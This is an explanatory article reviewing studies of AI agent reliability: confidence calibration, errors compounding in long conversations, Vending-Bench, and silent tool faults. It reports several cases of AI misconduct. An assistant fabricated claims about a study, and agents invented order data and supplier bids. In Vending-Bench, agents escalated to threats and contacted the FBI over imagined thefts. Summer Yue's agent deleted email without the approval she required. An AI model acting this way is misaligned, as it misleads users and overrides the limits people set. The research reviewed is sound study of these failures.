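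Across all six agents, 72% of the wrong answers in the buried version had a stated confidence of 80 or more. Sánchez warns that this figure depends on the grading. His automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". After provisional corrections, the share fell to about 50%. The gaps for GPT-5.6 Sol may be too large for the same reason. No agent declined to answer, but the required format included an answer every time, and abstaining earned no credit.

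Sánchez also describes an incident in which tone was a poor guide to accuracy. While he was preparing the paper with Fable 5's help, the model reported accurate tables from his results together with three unsupported claims about how the study worked. He noticed no obvious difference in tone or confidence between them. He caught the errors because the model's account of the study was inconsistent. After he challenged the inconsistency and checked the source documents, the model admitted that it had made the claims up. This is only one anecdote, but the kind of failure it describes is familiar.

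Other studies also find stated confidence unreliable unless developers train models specifically to express it accurately. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that, on long scientific answers, models trained to follow instructions mostly gave the same few high scores, which did not correlate with accuracy. Models that reason before answering did slightly better. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) also reports severe overconfidence. It found that probes could improve calibration on the kind of task they were trained on, but not reliably on programming and factual questions outside that training, which is more worrying for a company that hopes to rely on internal signals.

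Right-or-wrong rewards also seem to make models' confidence less reliable. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded models when an automatic check found their answers correct made them more accurate but worsened their calibration on unfamiliar tasks. An extra round of training on better-scaled confidence scores greatly reduced the calibration error, but discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was still only 61% on unfamiliar tasks. Adding reinforcement learning that took confidence into account raised it above 71% with four of the five methods tested. That is clearly better than chance, but many wrong answers would still get higher confidence than right ones.

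Some results are more encouraging. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to give a confidence score before and after reasoning. Their calibration also improved on two tests outside mathematics, one of difficult science questions and one of trivia. The paper treats SimpleQA separately, as a more extreme change from the training tasks, and notes that calibration on unfamiliar tasks remains difficult. *RL-ARC* (2026) reports that its training method kept confidence better calibrated on unseen tasks than an existing method did. The trained models also gave more low and middling confidence scores on those tasks, which is what a company would want from an agent facing an odd email.

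Improving calibration may not require training the model itself. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a method based on agreement between answers. When the language of the questions changed, the method's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But one variant that had done well on familiar data did worse than token probabilities when the type of mathematics changed. Good calibration on past emails is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unusual future ones.

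In all of these studies, "unfamiliar" means an intact question on a new subject, from another test or in another language. None of the results shows what happens to the score when a file is empty or a scan is garbled. The closest evidence is still a single case, Harrison.ai's X-ray of an apple, for which the model's internal score stayed high.

Under the penalty rule, an overconfident agent can score worse than one that never answers. Suppose the furniture company sets its threshold at 0.9, so that a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the agent states 98% confidence but is right only 82% of the time. Because 98% is above the threshold, the agent answers every time, and its average score is 0.82 − 0.18 × 9, or −0.8 points per reply.

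## How a run of odd inputs turns one error into many

Those scores measure each reply separately. In an email exchange, the software adds each of the agent's replies to the context for the next one. Suppose Dana Reyes doesn't notice that the quantities are invented and writes back, "Please add two desks." The context now holds an empty tool result and the agent's earlier message confirming 24 chairs and 6 desks. The agent will probably reply that she now has 8 desks, correctly adding two to a number it made up.

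If Reyes then sends a garbled scan of her office floor plan, the assistant may answer with confident details, as it did for the earlier unreadable file. The model continues text in a plausible way, and the conversation already contains an example of such a reply. So an error can lead to more errors because later replies build on it, or because it makes new mistakes more likely.

Both effects require the messages to share a context. If the furniture company's software starts a new context for each customer, the mistake about Reyes's order stays in her conversation. An agent that works through a whole inbox in one session can carry the mistake over to other people's mail.

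### Errors at a constant rate

A long sequence is likely to contain an error even if errors don't influence one another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives how long a sequence a model can complete under the simplifying assumptions that every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

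The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting H steps right is p^H. To find the length at which this chance falls to a chosen level s, set p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that handles 99% of emails correctly has roughly a 50% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 69 emails, because ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) is about 69. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy, rounded up to whole steps.

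| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

When an agent is almost always accurate, cutting its error rate to a tenth makes the sequence of emails it has an even chance of handling without error about ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this relationship to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. Likewise, if a batch of odd emails lowers the agent's accuracy from 99% to 90%, the length of that sequence drops from 69 emails to 7.

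### When one error raises the next error rate

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's error rate is 1% until its first mistake and 10% from then on. The chance of ten correct replies in a row is about 90% (0.99^10) before the first mistake and about 35% (0.9^10) after it.

Over 100 emails, the change makes errors bunch together. About 37% of runs (0.99^100) contain no error in either case, because the rate rises only after the first one. The company would expect one error per 100 emails at a constant 1%, and about 4.3 with the jump to 10%. Runs with at least one error would average almost seven with the jump, compared with fewer than two at the constant rate.

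The horizon formula doesn't capture this, since it only estimates when the first error will occur. An employee who read a few conversations might also be misled, because some would be flawless and others full of mistakes.

### A running total with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the running total. If the first word was "alarm", worth 88, and the second was "coach", worth −31, the correct totals were 88 and then 57. The list stayed in the context, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning.

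The main experiment used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first word right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns started close to 100% and declined as the conversation went on, though a constant accuracy of about 95% would have produced the same chance of reaching turn 15.

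The decline could come from the length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. In one version, every answer was correct. In others, they planted wrong answers at a chosen rate and in the same format. They measured accuracy at turn 100 in every version, so the conversations were equally long and any difference had to come from the errors.

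With a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

The models in the experiment made new mistakes more often when their context contained old ones. Passing on a wrong total can't explain this, because a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total is wrong. For example, if the history gives 60 instead of 57 and the next word is worth 10, then 70 is correct. The reply about 8 desks would also be correct under this rule.

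Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is the downside of models' ability to learn from examples in their context. Developers often use this ability by putting a few correct answers in the instructions. If the examples are the model's own wrong answers, the most likely continuation may be another wrong answer. The experiment is consistent with this explanation, but it measured only the models' behaviour, not what happened inside them.

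### Attempts to stop it

Three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. These included Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Size therefore largely removed the harm from length, but the models still lost accuracy as the share of planted errors rose.

Asking models to verify the previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before handling the next word had mixed results. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning did better at first, but the checks made their answers so long that they ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. The furniture company could tell its agent to review its earlier replies, but the same model would do the review, with the same errors in its context.

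Keeping only the most recent turns helped more. One Gemma3 model stayed accurate for longer, and the fewer turns the software kept, the better the model did. This works for a running total because the next answer depends only on the last total and the new word. An email agent that saw only the latest message would lose the customer's order, the delivery address and anything the company had promised.

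*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long dialogues, found a similar trade-off. In one type of task, showing the model only the user's messages reduced the drift caused by its own earlier replies. In another, those replies helped it keep to constraints that were easy to overlook.

Thinking models, which are trained to reason before they answer, did best. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Telling Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not have this effect.

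Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct result and not just a likely continuation. The software also removes a thinking model's old reasoning from the context, which may make the model approach each turn more independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer to earlier answers.

An email agent can't always ignore its earlier answers, though. It can recalculate the running total from the user's messages, which were all correct. But a delivery date it promised on Monday appears only in its own reply, and on Wednesday it has to confirm or correct that date. If the agent rechecks the source for Reyes's order, it finds an empty file, and it might then report the mistake or invent another order.

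The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent tests and estimated that 20% of the failures on general assistant questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks resembled the effect. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted errors. The judgements were subjective, and an agent may repeat a mistake because the original cause remains, not because it has seen its own mistake.

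### Requests that arrive in pieces

Customers often leave out something important and supply it in a later message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how models cope with this. It split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

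One conversation opens with the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that two melt every 15 minutes, and that he wants 60. A model that answers immediately has to invent these numbers.

Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction explains little of the loss.

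When instructions were split into pieces, most of the drop in scores came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. The good runs scored 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

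In the study, the models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on their earlier attempts. The confirmation to Reyes fits this description. If she sent the file again, the agent might still repeat the figure of 24 chairs from its first reply.

The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Unlike the running-total task, where every turn supplies what the model needs for a correct answer, a conversation that arrives in pieces requires the model to recognise that something is missing and wait for it. This difference may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. The reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

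Two simple remedies helped little. Removing most of the randomness from token selection made single-message answers much more consistent, but left a gap of around 30 points in the longer conversations. Repeating all the user's earlier messages in each turn raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it had the whole instruction from the start.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes this explanation. It argues that the simulated users were unusually passive, never correcting a model's wrong assumptions, and that the main problem is a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. Rewriting the users' messages to reduce this mismatch recovered much of the lost performance.

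The objection applies to some emails more than others, since Reyes might well correct the number of chairs but can't correct the delivery date. Laban and Hayashi also point out that their simulation made the task easier for the model in one way, because the user always supplied everything it needed in the end. A customer whose export keeps producing an empty file never supplies what the model needs.

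### A wrong number that stays in the conversation

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examined the other kind of accumulation, in which a model builds on an old error. Serval gave a ledger of 400 records to Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its thinking mode off. For each record, the model had to write the next number in the count, copy a code, add two integers, and flag the record as a duplicate if the code had appeared before.

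In 20 undisturbed runs, the model never miscounted, but its duplicate checks got worse over time. It wrongly flagged one of 3,860 new codes as a duplicate in the first half of the runs and 39 of 3,740 in the second half. The growing list of old codes may have interfered with its recognition of new ones, but the experiment couldn't separate this from the effect of length.

Serval then changed one number in the model's earlier output, raising the count at about step 100 by 10, and let the model carry on. In all 20 runs it continued from the wrong number without correcting it. Each new number was one higher than the last, so the model was still doing the step correctly, just as the agent did when it added two desks to six.

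Putting the true count before every message fixed the error within two steps in all 20 runs. In a harder version, a block of irrelevant text preceded each record, and the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. When the true count followed each block, no run had a wrong count.

A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again. Similarly, an employee who corrects the furniture company's agent once might see the old quantity again in a later email.

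Serval's software always had the true count. The company would need an equally reliable source, such as an order database, and would have to be careful about what else it added. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every record, as a developer might do as a precaution, the model mishandled a duplicate within the first 25 records in all eight runs. Serval ran these experiments on one small model with a very simple count, and the other models in his study came from the same family, so the rates are weak evidence about other agents.

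None of these three studies gave a model a series of empty files or garbled scans. The closest test to malformed input was Serval's irrelevant text, which resembles a long error log that a customer pastes in and that doesn't help with the reply. But Serval's text was intact, and the other experiments planted wrong answers or withheld information.

The phantom-image tests showed that models often invent content when an input is missing, and the running-total experiment showed that wrong answers in the context can lead to more of them. A run of broken inputs could plausibly lead a model to invent content and then make further errors because of it, but these experiments tested the two effects separately. An agent might also become more careful after several broken files in a row, particularly if it had pointed out the first one.

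### What holds for newer models

Sinha and colleagues, and Laban and Hayashi, tested models available in 2025. Newer results suggest that reasoning helps with long conversations but does not solve every problem. *Hy-MultiTurn* compared five model families with thinking on and off, and thinking raised every family's score, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The gains were smallest on tasks where the model had to hold back from acting, as an email agent must when a file is missing.

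GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 were the top two models in that test. Kimi K3 came third, with 74.2% on a score that accounts for importance but only 35.9% under strict scoring, so even strong models lose track of parts of long dialogues. These scores combine several kinds of failure, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss comes from a model's own earlier mistakes.

Self-conditioning of the kind seen in the running total is probably a smaller risk for an agent built on a thinking model than it was for the models without thinking. There is less reason to expect the agent to stop answering too early. Noticing that a tool has returned a wrong value is a separate skill, which a running total with correct inputs does not test.

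### A misread delivery date

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, gave agents a much longer task, running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, ordered products by email and instructed a second agent to restock the machine. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and all the models are now old.

The failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the agent assumed the products had arrived, although they might not come until the afternoon. The restocking agent then reported an error because the products were not in storage. The agent could have fixed this by waiting a few hours and checking again.

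In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a support team that did not exist, emailed an imaginary group of executives about a "critical system failure", and then announced that it was closing the business. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, so the agent wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for the police.

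Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money and sending nothing. The products had arrived, but the agent had checked the inventory only once, before the delivery. It wrote to the supplier every day and shortened the deadline it set from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 in compensation for an order that had cost $272.50.

Agents rarely recovered from such episodes. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of messages in which it did little useful work. It rechecked the date on an old delivery email, worked out that the products had arrived after its failed attempt to restock, and started selling again.

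Earlier errors in these emails seem to have led to later ones, since each accusation was in the context when the model wrote the next. But the test did not include a version with the accusations removed, as Sinha and colleagues' experiment did. The daily fee was also draining the account, so the agent had a real and growing problem to write about.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether a full context could explain the breakdowns. The software showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after it reached that limit, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the agent reached the limit and the day its sales stopped was 0.167. Nine averages make a small sample, but the weak correlation is evidence against the idea that the agents failed simply because their memory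 was full.

Later models have done much better on a harder version of the test. This version lasts a simulated year and adds late or failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes this figure to a version in which agents compete, but the Japanese technology site TechFeed lists it as the score for an agent working alone and gives lower results for the competition. TechRepublic also reports that the model invented supplier bids while achieving its record score, which is a different problem from misreading a delivery date.

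An average of $11,182 would be hard to reach if most runs collapsed in the first few weeks, so early breakdowns have probably become much rarer. The average could still include runs in which the agent was briefly confused and then recovered. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the same year. In *AutoVend* (2026), a separate test in which agents run a network of machines, four of the five models did worse than a simple program that manages stock by fixed rules.

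### An instruction lost from a long inbox

When the context filled up in Vending-Bench, the software dropped the oldest text. Other agents summarise it instead, which is called compaction, and the summary can omit an instruction the agent still needs. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that her agent had deleted email from her inbox although she had told it to wait for her approval. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary left out the instruction to wait.

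The number of emails was enough to cause this, even if none of them was malformed. If her explanation is right, the agent still had the task of clearing out an inbox but had lost the condition attached to it. The shortened context would have looked like a normal request, with no sign that a sentence was missing.

Yue attributes the deletions to the loss of an instruction when the conversation was summarized, but this is Yue's own explanation of a single incident. Comparing the summary with the original conversation would show whether the instruction had disappeared. Testing whether its loss caused the deletions would require running the agent repeatedly on a copy of the inbox, with the instruction kept in some summaries and left out of others.

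Compaction could also make an invented order harder to detect. A summary of Reyes's conversation might record that the company had confirmed 24 chairs and 6 desks but leave out the empty tool result. The agent would then have to open "order.csv" again to discover that the quantities had no source.

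## Wrong tool results and altered instructions that agents do not notice

If the agent opened "order.csv" again, the tool would at least return what the file contains, but a tool can also return something false. Suppose the agent looks up the delivery date for Dana Reyes's furniture while the warehouse system is restarting. The tool might return an error message, which would be a loud fault, or an outdated date from last week, which would be a quiet one. The old date has the same format as a correct one, so the agent can notice the fault only by comparing the date with something else it knows.

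*RITE* (2026), a test of e-commerce agents, defines a silent error as an incorrect intermediate value, such as a near-duplicate of the right item, a shifted number or a stale record. At the furniture company, these could be the oak version of a desk that the customer wants in walnut, a stock count of 40 instead of 4, and last week's delivery date.

An agent may receive a wrong result even when the tool itself works correctly. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, argues that such a failure should be attributed to the whole chain of agent, wrapper (the code that connects an agent to a service), programming interface and tool. If the furniture company's wrapper passed on only the first 50 lines of a 60-line order, the agent would confirm an incomplete order even though the database held all 60 lines.

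### One fault in each task

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice each kind of fault. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test in which agents operate simulated systems such as a file store, a trading account and a travel booking service. Kraishan drew 24 tasks at random, balanced across the systems, and used software placed between the agent and its tools to make a single call go wrong. Later calls worked normally, so an agent that noticed a wrong value could often get the right one by asking again.

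Three of the four faults were obvious: a timeout, a tool that had become unavailable, and an error that rejected a parameter's name, as if a developer had renamed it. In the fourth, the call succeeded, but the software silently altered the result before the agent received it, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

The 1,920 trials, some of them without a fault, tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen3 model, each in a version that reasons before acting and one that doesn't. In the table, a "flag" means that the agent treated the tool's result as a problem. A separate model judged this from the result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether there had been a fault.

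| What the agent received | Fault | Trials | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A timeout error | Loud | 379 | 91.6% |
| A message that the tool was unavailable | Loud | 273 | 91.2% |
| An error about a parameter's name | Loud | 284 | 91.2% |
| A wrong value in the right format | Quiet | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | None | 306 | 26.8% |

Overall, agents flagged 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of quiet ones. The three loud faults call for different responses (trying again, finding another tool, rewriting the request), but agents flagged them at almost the same rate. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a result. Timing doesn't explain the gap, since timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same point in a task.

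To catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something. It can detect a fuel level that exceeds the size of the tank, or a list that is shorter than it was a moment ago. But if a tool returns a price of $130 instead of $100, an agent that sees the price only once cannot tell that it is wrong. The 41% of quiet faults that agents missed probably include some that no reader could have caught.

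The measure also relies on what the agent wrote, so it would count an agent as having missed a wrong value if the agent noticed it and called the tool again without comment. The agents' instructions to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly may have discouraged them from mentioning problems. The judge model agreed with Kraishan's hand coding in 86% of a sample of trials, which is enough to trust a gap of 32 points but not small differences.

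The sample is also small, with the same 24 tasks recurring throughout, so the 95% confidence interval for quiet faults runs from 46% to 71%. Most of the models were small or at least about a year old, and stronger ones may detect more faults.

### What a flag is worth

Agents also flagged 26.8% of correct results, which makes their flags less useful. Suppose the furniture company's agent receives 10,000 tool results and 2% of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, are quietly wrong. At the rates in the experiment, the results would divide as follows.

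| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly wrong | 118 | 82 | 200 |
| Correct | 2,626 | 7,174 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,744 | 7,256 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,744 flagged results, 118 (4.3%) would be wrong, compared with 82 of the 7,256 unflagged results (1.1%). The agent is about 2.2 times as likely to flag a wrong value as a correct one, so a flag roughly doubles the overall 2% chance that a result is wrong, and the absence of a flag roughly halves it.

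If a company held back every flagged result, its staff would have to check more than a quarter of all results and would still miss the 82 of 200 faults that went unflagged. Replies often depend on several results. An email that draws on five has about a 4% chance of containing at least one wrong value that the agent didn't flag, assuming the faults are independent.

Nobody has a good figure for how often real tools return wrong values. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) ran an automatic detector over 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it fired on 0.8% of them. Some of these may be false alarms, since nobody confirmed them all, and the detector also misses many faults. If the true rate were 0.8%, a response flagged by an agent would have only a 1.7% chance of being wrong.

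The rate of false alarms could well be lower outside Kraishan's experiment, where the simulated systems produce many genuine errors of their own, such as failed logins. The 26.8% excludes calls that returned one of these errors, but an agent that has just dealt with a failed login may be quicker to see a problem in the next result. A company would have to measure both rates on its own agent before relying on flags.

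### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

In the running-total experiment, thinking models were much less affected by wrong answers in their context, but they had no such advantage with faulty tools. Across 450 matched pairs of trials, Kraishan found that the reasoning version of a model flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning version and changed its next action 10.4 points more often. The two versions recovered at about the same rate.

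One possible reason is that reasoning helps a model find another course of action more than it helps it check a value. But the measure of changing course counts any next action that differs from the one that failed, so it includes agents that accept a wrong value and move on to the next step. Qwen3 also accounted for much of both differences, and the drop in flags for DeepSeek could be chance. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, each with a fairly small allowance for reasoning, so the results may not hold for reasoning models in general.

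A trial counted as a recovery if the simulated system ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Because models choose tokens partly at random, even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline. Trials with a missing tool matched 39.9% of the time. Trials with the other three faults, including the quiet one, matched around 60% of the time, which is within ordinary variation.

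Quiet faults therefore look almost harmless by this measure, which is misleading for an agent that writes to customers. If the agent reads the wrong delivery date and emails it to Reyes, Reyes would wait in on the wrong day, but the date in the warehouse system would stay correct. Kraishan also points out that a wrong value that an agent only reads changes what it reports but not the system. A test that compares the order database before and after would pass the agent.

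*Outcome Monitors* found direct evidence of this, using faults copied from real incidents in working systems. Wrong values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them. About two thirds of those runs still counted as successes.

Faults looked milder still in an older test, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), in which agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o handled scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One part of the study compared types of fault, with 80 runs for each. Agents completed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses, and 93.75% with errors for sending too many requests. Partial responses are quiet faults if nothing marks them as incomplete.

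These percentages represent 79, 78 and 75 successful runs, so only four runs separate the highest result from the lowest. Fewer than one in five tool calls had a fault, and the tasks were short, so many runs probably contained no faults. The software judged success by the final state of the simulated system, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed flight, and didn't check what the agent had told the customer. Gupta's list of fault types includes an empty response, the fault closest to Reyes's file, but these experiments were not set up to produce it.

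### Faults that common sense can catch

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called ToolMaze, which has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. Each task is a chain of at least five tool calls that ends with an action such as sending an email or booking a flight. Quiet faults in the test had to alter values that later steps use, so an agent that continued without correcting for them would usually fail the task.

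The researchers also told the model that generated the faults to make them obvious enough for a reader to detect with common sense and no outside information. Examples include a negative stock count, a booking marked as confirmed with no booking number, and the weather in Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. In one version, only the first call returned a wrong result, and a second call would have returned the correct one. In the other, the tool stayed broken, so the agent had to use another tool or, if there was none, stop and report the problem.

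Agents did very badly with their usual instructions. The table shows, for some of the nine models, the share of tasks completed when quiet faults affected only the first call.

| Model | No fault | Quiet fault | Quiet fault, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 8.0% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
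| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 9.5% | 9.3% |

When the fault was hard to notice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from completing about 75% of the tasks to about 6%, although a second call would have fixed the problem. When the same kind of fault was obvious, it still completed 49%. Both rates are lower than Kraishan's 58.8%, partly because completing a task is harder than flagging a fault. An agent that remarks on a strange value and then uses it anyway has flagged the fault, but it will probably fail the task.

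Agents were warned that tools might fail or return unexpected data. They were instructed to consider whether fields were present and values reasonable, and to stop and say so if a step was impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved a great deal with the warning, but the smaller models hardly improved. Even with the warning, agents across all nine models recovered from about 81% of brief loud faults but only about 28% of brief quiet ones.

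Zhu and colleagues estimate that, among the six models with published weights, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points on fault-free tasks but only about 5 points in recovery from faults. This estimate is rough because the models come from different companies and differ in much more than size.

The ranking also calls for caution because the researchers used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the tasks, and these two models took the first two places when agents had the warning. They may simply be better, but a model could also have an advantage on tasks it helped to write.

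### When a warning helps

Kraishan instructed the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. This had no measurable effect on how often the agents flagged quiet faults. They flagged 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Recovery and false alarms didn't change either.

An earlier study, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. The researchers gave models simple sums together with the output of a calculator that was sometimes broken. In one example the correct answer was 25, and the broken calculator returned 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Some did much worse with the broken calculator than with no calculator.

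The researchers then added a disclaimer that "the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the models to verify the output. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81% and Command-R's from 29% to 42%. GPT-4 was already at 86% and gained only three points. For most models, a longer checklist covering the number's sign, size and digits worked about as well.

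These results may differ because the models could check the calculator's answers but not the delivery dates. A model can work out (2 + 3) × 5 itself and compare its answer with the calculator's, and for a harder sum it can still estimate the size of the answer. But it can't work out when a lorry will leave the furniture company's warehouse, so when it is told to verify the delivery date, it has nothing to compare the date with.

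Kraishan suggests a second reason. The models in the calculator study were given a single result and a question about it, whereas an agent in the middle of a task must also follow a plan and notice the problem along the way. A general instruction to check may be less effective for such an agent.

ToolMaze complicates this, because its agents were also in the middle of long tasks and the warning helped several of them a lot. But the faults it introduced were meant to be obvious, and its warning was much more specific about what to look for and what to do next. The agents that gained most were also built on stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the studies differed in all these ways, we can't tell which difference mattered. A good first test would be to run Kraishan's tasks with ToolMaze's warning.

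A warning can also do harm by making an agent reject correct results. Zhu and colleagues used theirs only on tasks with a fault, so their experiment could not measure this harm. It would matter to the furniture company, because an agent that refused to confirm one order in four would save its staff little work.

On this evidence, a specific warning might well lead a strong agent to question a delivery date that has already passed, but it would do little to help the agent catch a date that is wrong by two days. Ordinary code has a similar limit. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as a number out of range, but only 6 of 27 in which the error was inside plausible text.

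### Altered requests, procedures and tool descriptions

Agents rely on more than tool results. A company's returns policy may be out of date, a customer may leave out a detail, and a developer may describe a tool wrongly. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such errors by altering the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the descriptions of the tools. Unlike the studies above, they did not alter the tools' results.

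The researchers altered each input in three ways, by removing something the agent needed, adding something irrelevant, or making something false. This gave 12 kinds of alteration. When they removed information, a simulated user supplied it if the agent asked. Another model checked that every altered task had the same goal as the original and that an agent could still complete it.

Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from each of two existing tests, APEX-Agents and Toolathlon, once unaltered and once with each alteration. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon has long tasks in ordinary software applications. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the model's score on the unaltered tasks, so a fall from 88 to 47 is a loss of 41/88, or 46.6%.

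| Model | APEX-Agents, unaltered | Altered | Loss | Toolathlon, unaltered | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

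DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of all ten models on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, but with altered inputs it dropped 41 points and fell well below GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model ran each version only once, and one task is worth up to four points, so luck may have raised its first score a little, but hardly enough to explain the drop.

More capable models tended to lose less. The three with the highest scores on a published index of general capability, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, lost on average less than half as much as the others. But the link was weak, and with only ten models it could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on that index, but one lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and the other 46.6%. Kimi K3 lost 2.5% on APEX-Agents and 28.1% on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring robustness in the setting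 where the agent will work, and the furniture company would be wise to do that before choosing a model.

In the professional tasks, changes to the written procedures did the most harm. In Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did by far the most harm, even though the agent could have asked for what was missing. These comparisons cover only five of the ten models. An agent that answers customers' email faces both problems, since it follows company policy and customers often forget to mention things.

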